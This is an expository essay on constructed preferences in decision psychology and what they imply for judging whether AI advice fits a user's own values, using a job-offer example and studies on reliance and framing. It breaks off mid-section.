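# Constructed preferences and the standard that AI advice should fit the user's own values

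## What does it mean for AI advice to fit a person's own values?

A person asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city that would raise her salary by a third but put her three hours by train from her parents and most of her friends. The chatbot recommends the job and she takes it. People ask AI systems many such questions about work, relationships and medical treatment, and researchers want to know when people are right to act on the answers. Often nobody can point to a correct answer, so a common test is whether the advice fits the person's own values. But psychologists who study decisions have found that people often work out what they prefer while they are choosing, and whoever advises them at that point can influence the preferences they form.

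### Reliance, and a table with missing labels

Reliance means acting on advice, or letting it change one's judgement. It is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, so someone short of time may distrust a system and still do what it recommends. Appropriate reliance means following advice that deserves it and disregarding advice that does not. Researchers usually set out the possibilities in a table.

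| | The person follows the advice | The person sets it aside |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is correct | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is incorrect | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

The table works when the correct answer can be established. If an AI system sees a fracture on a scan and the doctor does not, a second scan can show who was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of scoring people's decisions. Ten compared only the advice with the final decision. Another ten also used the person's initial judgement, which separates people persuaded by good advice from people who already agreed with it. The remaining two examined whether the AI's influence on the person was helpful or harmful. All three methods need a known answer because they score both the advice and the decision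 as correct or incorrect.

A speaker at the Origen Workshop listed two assumptions behind the table: that "good" advice means correct advice, judged against a known ground truth, and that people either adopt advice or reject it. Neither assumption fits the job question well. The woman might accept the chatbot's account of her situation and still turn the job down, which is neither adoption nor rejection. The lack of a ground truth is the bigger problem. Parts of her question do have correct answers, such as what rents are like in the new city and whether the employer is solvent, and a chatbot that gets the rents wrong has made an ordinary mistake. But even when she knows the facts, she still has to decide how much money and advancement should count against living near her family, and two people with the same facts could reasonably decide differently.

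Changing how reliance is scored does not help much. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by its outcome. If an AI system gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, the same act of reliance counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would rather call reliance appropriate when the person can expect the AI to do better than they would alone. This standard is an improvement for loans, but it does not solve the problem for the job offer, where there is no measure of doing well.

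In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recognise that career guidance and relationship advice have no clear benchmark. They propose judging reliance by its results, so that a person over-relies when they follow the AI and do not get the outcome they desired. This makes the table usable again, but desires can change. If the woman wanted to stay close to her friends in March and by December cares mostly about her new team, somebody has to decide which desire the outcome should satisfy.

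### The standard and its two versions

The value-consistency standard uses the same table with different row labels. Relying on advice is appropriate when it fits the user's own values. Following advice that does not fit them is over-reliance, and not following advice that does is under-reliance.

Part of the appeal of this standard is that the system's designer doesn't have to decide how people should live. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, points out that people have little reason to choose an advisor with a built-in creed, such as utilitarianism or Stoicism, unless they already half accept that creed. A personalised advisor would instead help users live better "by their own lights". The same standard can also help identify harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, count a conversation with an AI assistant as disempowering partly to the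 extent that it moves users towards judgements or actions that don't fit their values.

The difference between values and preferences matters here, though the words are often used interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a person's subjective comparison of one thing with another. Preferring the new job to the old one is an example. Values are more general. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory much of this research uses, distinguishes ten, including security, achievement and benevolence. In *Understanding values* (2022), he holds that values apply across situations, serve as standards for judging actions, and have an order of importance that differs from person to person. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives the example of honesty, which may matter at work, in sport, in politics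 and among friends.

A preference can have little to do with a person's values. The woman may prefer to stay because she loves her parents, or because she hates packing. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that AI systems that represent what people care about purely as preferences mix values with every other influence on choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a preference ranking also leaves out what a value means to the person who holds it.

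So the standard comes in two versions. On one, the recommended option has to fit the user's preferences. On the other, the reasons given for it have to fit the user's values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, draw a closely related line between "decision alignment" and "reason alignment", and illustrate it with a parent who puts family first and has to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One advisor recommends the family time because being present is a way of caring for them. Another also recommends the family time, but on the ground that refusing now leaves the parent free for a bigger offer later. A third recommends the promotion, because the extra money will support the children in the long run. The career-minded argument for staying at home gets the decision right and the reasons wrong, and the family-minded argument for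 promotion does the reverse. (Park and colleagues infer the right decision from the person's scores on a values questionnaire. They do not ask which option the person prefers, so their decision alignment is a near relation of the preference version and not quite the same thing.)

Neither version is sufficient. If the standard requires only that the reasons fit the woman's values, it allows both recommendations, because an articulate advisor can find a family-minded argument for moving as well as for staying. The preference version does pick out an option if she already prefers one, but people with a firm preference have the least need to ask for advice.

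### What has to be true for the standard to work

The standard can be applied to the job offer only if the woman's values meet four conditions. They must exist before the chatbot answers, rank the two options, and not depend on what the chatbot tells her. Someone, whether the woman, the chatbot or a researcher, must also be able to find out what they are.

Her values can exist beforehand without her being able to recite them. Schwartz thinks that values rarely affect everyday decisions consciously, and that people notice them mainly when two values they cherish conflict. A woman who has visited her parents every Sunday for ten years plausibly valued closeness to them all along, even if she never put it into words. It is much less obvious that she had already ranked this job, in this city, against her present life before the offer arrived. It is therefore easier to assume that general values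 exist beforehand than that particular preferences do, and decision research has cast the most doubt on the latter.

Even long-held values may fail to rank the options. In the logic of preference, a ranking is complete when, for any two options A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A:

A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways in which a ranking can fall short of this. Sometimes there is exactly one way to fill the gap, and the person would find it with more information or reflection. Sometimes there are several ways to fill it, and nothing determines which one the person will reach. And sometimes the person cannot fill it at all, because the options have different advantages that they cannot compare. If the woman's gap is of the first kind, the advice can still be checked against the ranking she would reach on reflection.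 In the other cases, "take the job" neither fits her ranking nor conflicts with it. Ordering her values by importance does not fill the gap either, because she can put family above achievement without hesitation and still not know whether her presence or her salary would serve her family better.

Suppose next that the chatbot argues eloquently for ambition, and she comes to care more about her career as a result. A week later, she reports values that fit the advice very well. Had the chatbot argued as eloquently for staying, she might have reported values that fitted that advice instead. If any sufficiently persuasive advice can pass this test, she can't use the test to decide whether to follow the advice. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman (2026) found that a brief conversation with a chatbot temporarily moved people's priorities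 towards personal concerns, even though the chatbot had instructions not to recommend a decision. A personalised advisor can hold to the values the user started with, or it can keep adjusting to the user's current values, including those it may have helped to produce. Lang calls this choice the Anchoring Problem.

None of this makes it wrong for advice to change what somebody cares about. Good friends often do it. The only problem is that the changed values can't serve as an independent check on that advice. The standard can still work when the advice has had some influence. If the conversation makes the woman slightly more ambitious but she would prefer to stay either way, the same advice fits her values before and after.

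The last presupposition is that someone can find out what the user values. If the woman has no ranking, or only the one the chatbot gave her, there is no independent basis for judging whether the advice fits. If she has a ranking that nobody can discover, the advice either fits it or doesn't, but nobody can tell which. Lang considers two sources of evidence, users' reports about themselves and their digital traces, and finds neither sufficient alone. People may deceive the system or know themselves poorly, and purchases and search histories leave a good deal out and need interpreting. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with their data. Because a transcript often does not show what the user values, they mostly rated a conversation's potential to disempower someone rather than whether it had done so.

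### What people ask

How far real requests meet these conditions depends partly on what people ask for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as authorities on subjective personal questions. They sorted these questions by task and, within each task, separated requests for a verdict, which they call oracle use, from requests for help with one's own thinking.

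| What the user wants | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| To understand oneself or others | Interpreter: "Why do I keep procrastinating?" | Contextualizer: "List common reasons for procrastination" |
| A judgement | Evaluator: "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator: asks what might make the criticism fair or unfair |
| To choose an action | Decision-Maker: "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist: asks for approaches to identifying fitness goals |
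| To express something | Ghost-writer: asks for a finished message | Editor: asks for changes to the user's own draft |

"Should I take the job?" is a Decision-Maker question. The fitness example goes further because the user asks the system to supply the goal itself, and people normally check advice against their goals.

Cheng and colleagues applied this typology to two public collections: 60,376 prompts from WildChat, a set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and 8,526 from ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026. They used a language model to classify the prompts. Its labels matched those of two human annotators on 72 and 74 per cent of a test sample; chance agreement would be 11 per cent. Personal questions made up 18 per cent of the WildChat prompts and 38 per cent of the ThoughtTrace ones. Among these, people who wanted an interpretation or a judgement asked for a verdict more than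 90 per cent of the time. People choosing an action asked for a verdict in 44 per cent of cases in one collection and 45 per cent in the other, and otherwise asked for options or likely consequences.

Public collections may miss what people ask in private, so the researchers also recruited 52 American adults who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. They donated their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages written between December 2022 and August 2026. Within the same person, the odds that a personal question took the oracle form rose by about 40 per cent a year. The WildChat data show no overall rise, and among the donors oracle requests held steady as a share of all messages, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing. The evidence for an upward trend therefore comes from a small group of committed users, and the models changed a great deal over the same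 years.

The donors did not know their own habits well. Before seeing the analysis, they ranked the roles in which they used AI, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent one. When an oracle role was among a donor's three most common uses, the donor left it out or ranked it in the bottom three 49 per cent of the time, against 19 per cent for the other roles. As a group, they ranked Decision-Maker third when it was first, and Deliberator second when it was second to last. Some may have understood the roles differently from the classifier, although 92 per cent agreed afterwards that the report described their use accurately. Misjudging how one talks to a chatbot is different from misjudging what one values, but a values questionnaire also depends on self-description, and these donors misdescribed their own behaviour, often from the past six months.

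Many were unhappy with what they saw, and 19 of the 52 said they meant to ask for fewer verdicts. Only six leaned towards an AI that tells them what to do, while 22 leaned towards one that helps them reach their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance of the two. Cheng and colleagues did not track what anyone did with the answers, so the study cannot show whether these people relied on AI too much. One donor described tending to ask the AI to decide when under stress or facing a big decision, then going back to working things out alone once life is normal again.

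## Do people have settled preferences before they choose?

The value-consistency standard works for the woman with the job offer only if she already has a ranking of the two lives open to her before the chatbot answers. Economists traditionally assumed that people have such rankings and that any sensible way of asking will reveal the same ranking. Around 1970, psychologists began to test this by asking people the same question in two ways. The answers often conflicted, and many researchers concluded that people form many of their preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. Others think that people already have preferences but need practice to discover them. Both camps have good evidence, partly because they have studied different kinds of decisions.

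### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payouts. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

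Someone with a single ranking of two bets should put the higher price on the one they picked. But 127 of the students put the higher price on the long shot every time they had picked the safer bet. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not their later prices matched their choices, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then asked for buying prices instead of selling prices, and finally had people play the bets for real money. The table shows the share of choices that contradicted the person's own prices.

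| Experiment | After choosing the safer bet | After choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |

The lopsidedness is important because carelessness alone doesn't obviously explain why people contradicted themselves so much more often after choosing the safer bet. The students who played for money also had ample opportunity to correct careless answers. They made each choice three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider.

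Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets three times out of three. His final prices were 400 points for that bet and 550 for the long shot. If S is the safer bet and L the long shot, his answers amount to

S ≻ L ~ 550 points ≻ 400 points ~ S,

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and ~ means "is worth the same as". By this reckoning he preferred the safer bet to itself. When the experimenter asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah."

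His answers violate an assumption called procedure invariance, which holds that any two sound ways of asking for a ranking will produce the same one. Yet his ranking never changed within either method. He chose the safer bet all three times, and he always set a higher price on the long shot, though that price varied between 500 and 650 points. A researcher who repeated only one of the questions would therefore have concluded that he had a settled preference.

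The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics." They tried, among other things, to rule out the possibility that students answered carelessly because nothing was at stake, but the reversals persisted. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas. Some of the inconsistency is probably noise, and Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both the response format and random variation in choice. If they are right, fewer people truly rank the bets in two ways than the reversals suggest, but the format still contributes.

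### The same outcomes in different words

Describing the same options in different words can also change what people choose. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme, although its outcome was the same.

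This result violates description invariance, the assumption that people will rank the same options the same way under any accurate description. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students (72 minus 22 per cent) would have chosen differently had they read the other version, though each student read only one, so no individual was observed switching. The rest may have had a preference that neither wording would change.

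Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by the point from which people measure outcomes. "Saved" invites them to count up from everyone dying, and "die" to count down from everyone living. In both directions, each further life makes less difference than the one before. If v is the subjective value of an outcome, and people take the probabilities at face value, then

v(200 saved) > ⅓ v(600 saved), but v(400 deaths) < ⅔ v(600 deaths).

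Values for deaths are negative, so the second line means that 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths. People therefore avoid risk with gains and take risks with losses.

The usual objection is that the descriptions are not equivalent. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the certain programme look better than it is. In experiments published by the psychologist David Mandel in 2014, the framing effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly" 200, although other researchers have since found framing effects with clarified wording. The effect also disappeared when the political scientist James Druckman told people both how many would live and how many would die. Large replications of the original experiment have found a smaller effect in the same direction. Wording therefore affects people's choices, but a fuller description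 can remove much of its influence, which is encouraging for anyone designing an advisor.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows people holding a firm preference and failing to apply it. They asked 150 students to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, which 73 per cent picked, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3 per cent picked the risky gain with the sure loss. Added up, these come to:

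- sure gain, risky loss: a 25 per cent chance to win $240 and a 75 per cent chance to lose $760;
- risky gain, sure loss: a 25 per cent chance to win $250 and a 75 per cent chance to lose $750.

The unpopular combination is better whatever happens, and when another 86 students saw the totals, all of them chose it. Both groups already preferred winning more and losing less before they were asked, but the layout of the first question hid which combination fit that preference.

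### Prices from a random number

People can weigh two bets differently on different occasions and, more surprisingly, may have no idea what a bottle of wine is worth to them. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and Belgian chocolates. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one for the dollar amount given by the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. The purchases were real, because a random device could make either answer binding for one product.

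Students with numbers in the highest fifth of the class offered $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. In economic theory, a consumer has a reservation price, a maximum they will pay, which exists before anyone asks and which an irrelevant number cannot change. These students apparently had no such price. They had little idea how much to pay, but they knew which products they liked more. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one.

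To test whether people's prices are inconsistent only because they lack information about the goods, Ariely and colleagues let participants sample what they were pricing. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second tone, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need for tones of various lengths. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds in which participants named a price and heard the tone if that price was low enough. Yet both groups charged more for longer tones, in much the same proportions. An economist who looked only at one group's prices could easily mistake this orderly behaviour for a stable underlying preference.

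In a version with tones lasting up to ten minutes and social security numbers as anchors, people with higher numbers again demanded more money to listen. But their numbers made no difference to how they ranked the tone among everyday annoyances such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. People seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was, but not how to convert that into dollars.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust these findings. Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects* that the economists Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis re-examined the effect for common goods and found "very weak anchoring effects". By contrast, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, combined earlier data with new replications and found that anchoring generally affects willingness to pay across different procedures.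 Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in economics*, pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, which was smaller than early studies had reported and larger when the anchor was not random.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects on judgements of all kinds, finds an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which remains large after correction for publication bias. It also reports weaker or absent effects when the anchor is a random number and when people have money at stake, although Li and colleagues found that money made no discernible difference. The social security experiment, the most famous demonstration, had both features, so its result is among the least secure.

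Anchors that look informative have influenced people more reliably than random ones, and advisors supply the informative kind. If a chatbot remarks that people usually want a 20 per cent raise to relocate, nobody will think the number is random. But the effect of an informative anchor is weaker evidence that preferences are constructed, because someone who moves towards it may have had no figure in mind, or may have had one and sensibly revised it.

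*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports that people sometimes cannot tell whether an experience is good or bad, let alone how much it is worth, even after sampling it. The researchers asked some students whether they would pay to attend a poetry reading by their professor, and others whether they would attend if they were paid. The first group came to see the reading as a treat and the second as a chore. A professor's poetry suits this experiment because most people have never had to form a view of it. The result does not show that people are equally unsure about experiences such as dental surgery.

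### How the question gets into the answer

Paul Slovic drew such results together in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). He argued that people often build a preference while answering, and that the way they are asked helps shape it. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the same view to AI systems that learn what users want, and treats eliciting a preference as an intervention in forming it. People may still base their answers on considerations they really have. Two better-specified accounts start from such considerations and explain how the question changes the influence of each.

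Query theory concerns the order in which considerations come to mind. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan developed it in 2007 to explain why people demand more to give up an object, such as a mug, than they would pay to get it. On their account, a person setting a price silently asks why they would want the object and why they would not. Whichever question comes first gets the fuller answer, partly because people tire and partly because the thoughts it produces make opposing ones harder to recall. Owners begin with reasons to have the mug and buyers begin with reasons to keep their money, so they reach different prices from much the same thoughts.

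To test this, the researchers had people list their thoughts as they decided, and scored the order. If I is the median position of the thoughts that favour having the object, D the median position of the thoughts against it, and n the number of thoughts, the score is

2(D − I) / n.

The score runs from 1, when every favourable thought comes first, to −1, when every unfavourable one does. Sellers averaged 0.62 and buyers 0.26, so both tended to start with the attractions, but buyers less strongly. By itself, this could mean that people who already like the mug think of its merits first. Stronger evidence came when the researchers told sellers to begin with the drawbacks and buyers with the attractions, and the price gap shrank or disappeared.

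A chatbot can set the order in which the woman considers her reasons without taking sides. If it asks what excites her about the new job before asking what she would miss, she may recall fewer Sunday lunches than if it had started by asking about her parents. Everything she lists would be true and would matter to her in either conversation.

The other account is about how much weight people give each consideration. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that someone pricing a bet starts from the amount to be won, which is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss. The adjustment is usually too small, so long shots with big prizes get high prices. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their buying-price experiment supports this account. Across 49 pairs of bets, the larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more often people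 priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize had no bearing on which bet they chose (−0.03). Potential losses strongly predicted which bet people chose but did not affect which one they priced higher.

A small calculation shows how this could reverse a decision about a job. Suppose the woman would give the new job 8 out of 10 for money and 3 for closeness to her family, and her present life 5 for money and 7 for closeness. Let w be the weight she gives to money and 1 − w the weight she gives to closeness. The new job scores higher when

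8w + 3(1 − w) > 5w + 7(1 − w),

which is to say when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights she stays, by 6 points to 5.5. If a question phrased in money ("what salary would make the move worth it?") raises w to 0.6, she goes, by 6 to 5.8. She has not learned anything new or changed any of her ratings. Real people do not carry such scores around, and the arithmetic flatters the precision of the process, but it shows why a modest change in emphasis is enough when two options are close.

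Asking people to choose can itself affect the preference they express. In work published in 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a much higher cost. About two thirds of the people asked to choose between them took the one that saved more lives. Others had to name the cost at which the two would be equally good, and nearly all of their answers implied that the extra lives were not worth the extra money. People who have to choose seem to rely on the consideration they think more important, perhaps because that is easy to defend. It is not obvious which answer shows people's real view, so a researcher who calls one a distortion needs a reason for preferring the other.

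### Preferences that people discover

Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to debunk the reversals, later proposed a theory that allows for them. Under his discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, people have consistent preferences but need experience to act on them. They respond impulsively when a task is new. With practice, feedback and something at stake, their choices come to reflect what they want, and eventually they also take into account that other people behave sensibly. On this view, laboratory experiments observe people who are still new to the task.

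In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether had people price bets in repeated auctions, with feedback after each round. The familiar reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth, people's prices generally agreed with their choices, and the remaining reversals no longer ran mostly in one direction. The economist John List found something similar outside the laboratory. At a sports-card show, he gave visitors one of two souvenirs at random and offered to swap it for the other. If people know which they prefer, about half should have received the one they liked less and want to trade. Fewer than a quarter of the ordinary collectors traded, but nearly half of the professional dealers did. In his 2003 article, List also tested whether dealers are simply a different sort of person, and he concluded that experience itself makes much of the difference.

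These results rule out the view that construction is a permanent feature of every choice, but they are less clear about what experience teaches. Ariely and colleagues point out that bidders in auctions like Cox and Grether's moved their bids towards the market price, and they ran their own auctions to see where bids would settle. In groups of six to eight, 53 students competed for payment to hear the unpleasant tone. Bids drew closer together within each group, but groups that had started from a 10-cent anchor did not converge with groups that had started from a dollar. The average payment was 8 cents a tone in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. People can become consistent by learning from one another without discovering anything about themselves. A similar doubt applies to List's dealers, because someone who buys souvenirs to sell them has learned not to get attached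 to stock, which is different from finding out which souvenir they like.

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar who had done much to document constructed preferences, raised a different objection in 2008. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until the right experience reveals them. Someone can be disposed to love a product that hasn't been invented yet, and clever wording won't make them love one that doesn't suit them. Experiments tend to miss inherent preferences because they study small shifts in a single choice, usually between options with offsetting advantages.

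The designs of the classic experiments support his view. The bets in each pair had nearly the same expected value, and both disease programmes saved 200 people on average. Researchers choose such options because a change of wording has no visible effect when one option is much more attractive. The size of the effects is therefore a poor guide to how often wording decides choices in daily life, where people often find one option much more attractive. It is a better guide to the decisions on which people seek advice, because they rarely ask a chatbot which job to take when they already strongly prefer one.

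Simonson's argument also has a drawback, because an inherent preference that emerges only after somebody has lived with an option may be real but can't be used to check advice beforehand. If the woman is the kind of person who would flourish in the new city, neither she nor the chatbot can look that up in March. She also has little chance to discover her preference in the way Plott describes. A trader can price the same thing fifty times in an afternoon, but she will make a move like this a few times in her life, wait a year or more to see how it turns out, and never see how the alternative would have gone.

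### Values that last for years

The case that people have settled preferences is strongest for values. Kanwal and Tran describe layers of preferences, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments tied to identity to abstract values, which they treat as relatively persistent. The research they cite on values draws heavily on Schwartz.

Schwartz's ten values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle according to the motives behind them. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, tend to go together. Values on opposite sides conflict, as openness to change does with conservation and self-enhancement does with self-transcendence. Benevolence, or caring for the people one is close to, is opposite achievement. The theory therefore predicts that the two values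 involved in the job offer will conflict, but it does not predict how a particular person will resolve that conflict.

His Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ, measures these priorities indirectly. The original has 40 short descriptions of people, each in terms of what matters to them, such as having new ideas or living in safe surroundings. Respondents say how much each person is like them on a six-point scale, so they never have to name their values or think of them as such. Some people find everyone in the list rather like themselves, and researchers correct for this by subtracting a person's average across all the items from their average for each value:

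priority of a value = mean score on its items − mean score on all items.

The result measures how important a value is to a person relative to their other values, which is what matters when two of them conflict.

Scores on questionnaires about values are fairly stable over time. Taciano Milfont, Petar Milojev and Chris Sibley followed New Zealand adults for three years and reported in 2016 that people largely kept their positions relative to one another. Someone who cared more about security than most did at the start usually still did at the end. No comparable evidence is available for what people would pay for a keyboard. Values do change, for instance with age and new roles, and Rahman's experiment with chatbots shows that a conversation can shift them for a while, but people don't form them anew each time they answer a question.

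Still, this kind of stability is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares people with one another, so it doesn't directly show that the woman will keep putting benevolence above achievement. It also comes from giving people the same questionnaire twice. Lichtenstein and Slovic's student would have passed that test, since he ranked the bets the same way each time he chose and the same way each time he named prices, and contradicted himself only between the two. A stricter test would measure values with different methods or wording and check whether the order stayed the same. The long-term studies make it hard to believe that people invent their values while filling in the form, but they don't show that a person's top two priorities would stay in the same order if the format changed, especially when the two are close.

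### Which decisions come with a preference

Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 paper *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* compares two assumptions about preferences. Some researchers assume that people can state a considered view on nearly anything, and others that people have only a few basic values and must work out the rest when asked. Fischhoff thought each assumption could be right for different questions. People are likely to have a view ready when the issue is familiar and matters to them, they have experienced its consequences, those consequences are few and easy to compare, and their different roles in life do not conflict on it.

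Familiarity with a product helps people form settled preferences, though less than one might expect. Everyone in Ariely and colleagues' class knew what wine and chocolate were, but the prices they gave still followed the anchor. Their rankings of similar products, however, hardly varied. A shopper who asks an AI system which of two keyboards to buy probably has a preference that the advice can fit or fail to fit. If the shopper asks how much extra to pay for the better one, they may have only a range of acceptable amounts, and any figure within it could come to feel right. Repeated purchases narrow that range more reliably when buyers use the product and learn from it than when they see only what other people pay.

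If one option is better in every respect a person cares about, they have a preference even if they haven't noticed it, as Tversky and Kahneman's students showed when they saw the totals. An advisor who adds up the totals helps them apply that preference. When the options have different advantages, the ranking depends on how much each advantage counts, which response formats and question order can change. Some of these rankings are still settled. Many people would refuse to live apart from their small child for any plausible salary, and no way of asking is likely to change that.

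General values are the most likely to exist before the conversation, but putting family first is not enough for the woman to decide whether to go. If she once lived far from her parents and hated it, she probably also has a settled dislike of living far away, and a chatbot that ignores this is giving her bad advice. She may still have no settled idea of how large a raise would make up for the distance.

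## How does an AI advisor change the preferences it is asked to serve?

The woman with the job offer is still undecided, so she asks a chatbot. Its reply can change what she believes about the two lives, how much weight she gives to each consideration, and which life she chooses. One of these changes can happen without the others, and not all of them are a problem for a standard that checks advice against her values.

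The made-up scores used earlier show why. With equal weights on money and closeness to her family, staying scores 6 points and the new job scores 5.5. Suppose the chatbot points out that the contract lets staff work from anywhere on Fridays and Mondays, which she had missed. She raises the new job's score for closeness from 3 to 5, and it wins by 6.5 to 6. Only her beliefs have changed, so she can still check the advice against her original weights. Suppose instead that the chatbot tells her nothing new but dwells on money until she gives it enough extra weight for the new job to win. She would then be checking the advice against weights the chatbot helped to set. Or she may take the job without changing her beliefs or her weights, because the chatbot recommended it and she was tired of thinking about the decision. Then the advice does not fit her values, and by the standard she has over-relied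 on it.

An ordinary conversation gives the chatbot at least seven openings to change one of these things.

| What the chatbot does | How it might go with the job offer | What it is most likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions | It asks about her career goals and not about her parents | Weights |
| Selects considerations | It covers promotion prospects at length and friendships in a line | Beliefs and weights |
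| Orders and words them | It puts "a third more pay" before "three hours away" | Weights |
| Lists options | It offers "accept" and "decline" but not "ask to work remotely" | Choice |
| Recommends one | "I would take it" | Choice |
| Gives reasons | "Your parents would be proud of you" | Beliefs and weights |
| Remembers | It notes that she is "career-focused" and uses this next month | Later advice |

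### How a question's wording returns as advice

The woman influences the conversation before the chatbot does, by how she words her question. Say she thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of passing the new employer's probation period. On a good day she tells the chatbot that, and on a bad day she says she has a 40 per cent chance of failing, which is the same information.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether this kind of rewording changes what language models recommend. They wrote 240 decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each had a 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent chance of a good outcome, worded as either the chance of getting it or the chance of not getting it. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each version in a separate conversation.

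The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of 6,644 comparisons. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" made up only 0.63 per cent. In 92 per cent of the changes, wording that stressed the bad outcome moved the answer one step towards "no", from "uncertain" to "no" 1,301 times and from "yes" to "uncertain" 681 times. Three people who rated a sample of the answers without knowing the wording also found that answers to questions stressing the bad outcome emphasised risk more and were more directive.

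Models' answers vary a little each time, but this does not explain the result. When Zhang and colleagues put questions to three of the models repeatedly, the answers differed much more between wordings than between repetitions of one wording. The rate of change depended a good deal on the model, ranging from 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL to 63 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven. It is also fairly easy to reduce, since putting the probabilities into a standard form cut it from 34 to 7 per cent in the three-model test.

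On a bad day, the woman may therefore word her question gloomily, get a "no" from the chatbot where it would otherwise have answered "uncertain", and take this for a second opinion. If she checks whether the answer fits how she feels, she will find that it does, because her mood influenced both. On a good day, she might have received a more encouraging answer and found that it fitted too. Zhang and colleagues studied only the models, so they did not show that people follow the changed advice. But a change from "uncertain" to "no" could easily matter to someone who has not made up her mind.

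### Being asked and feeling understood

Chatbots increasingly ask questions before giving advice, which is reasonable because they need information about users' priorities to fit advice to them. But a question also selects which preference the user will form next. If the chatbot asks whether the woman cares more about salary or promotion, she may form a new ranking of the two that leaves out her parents.

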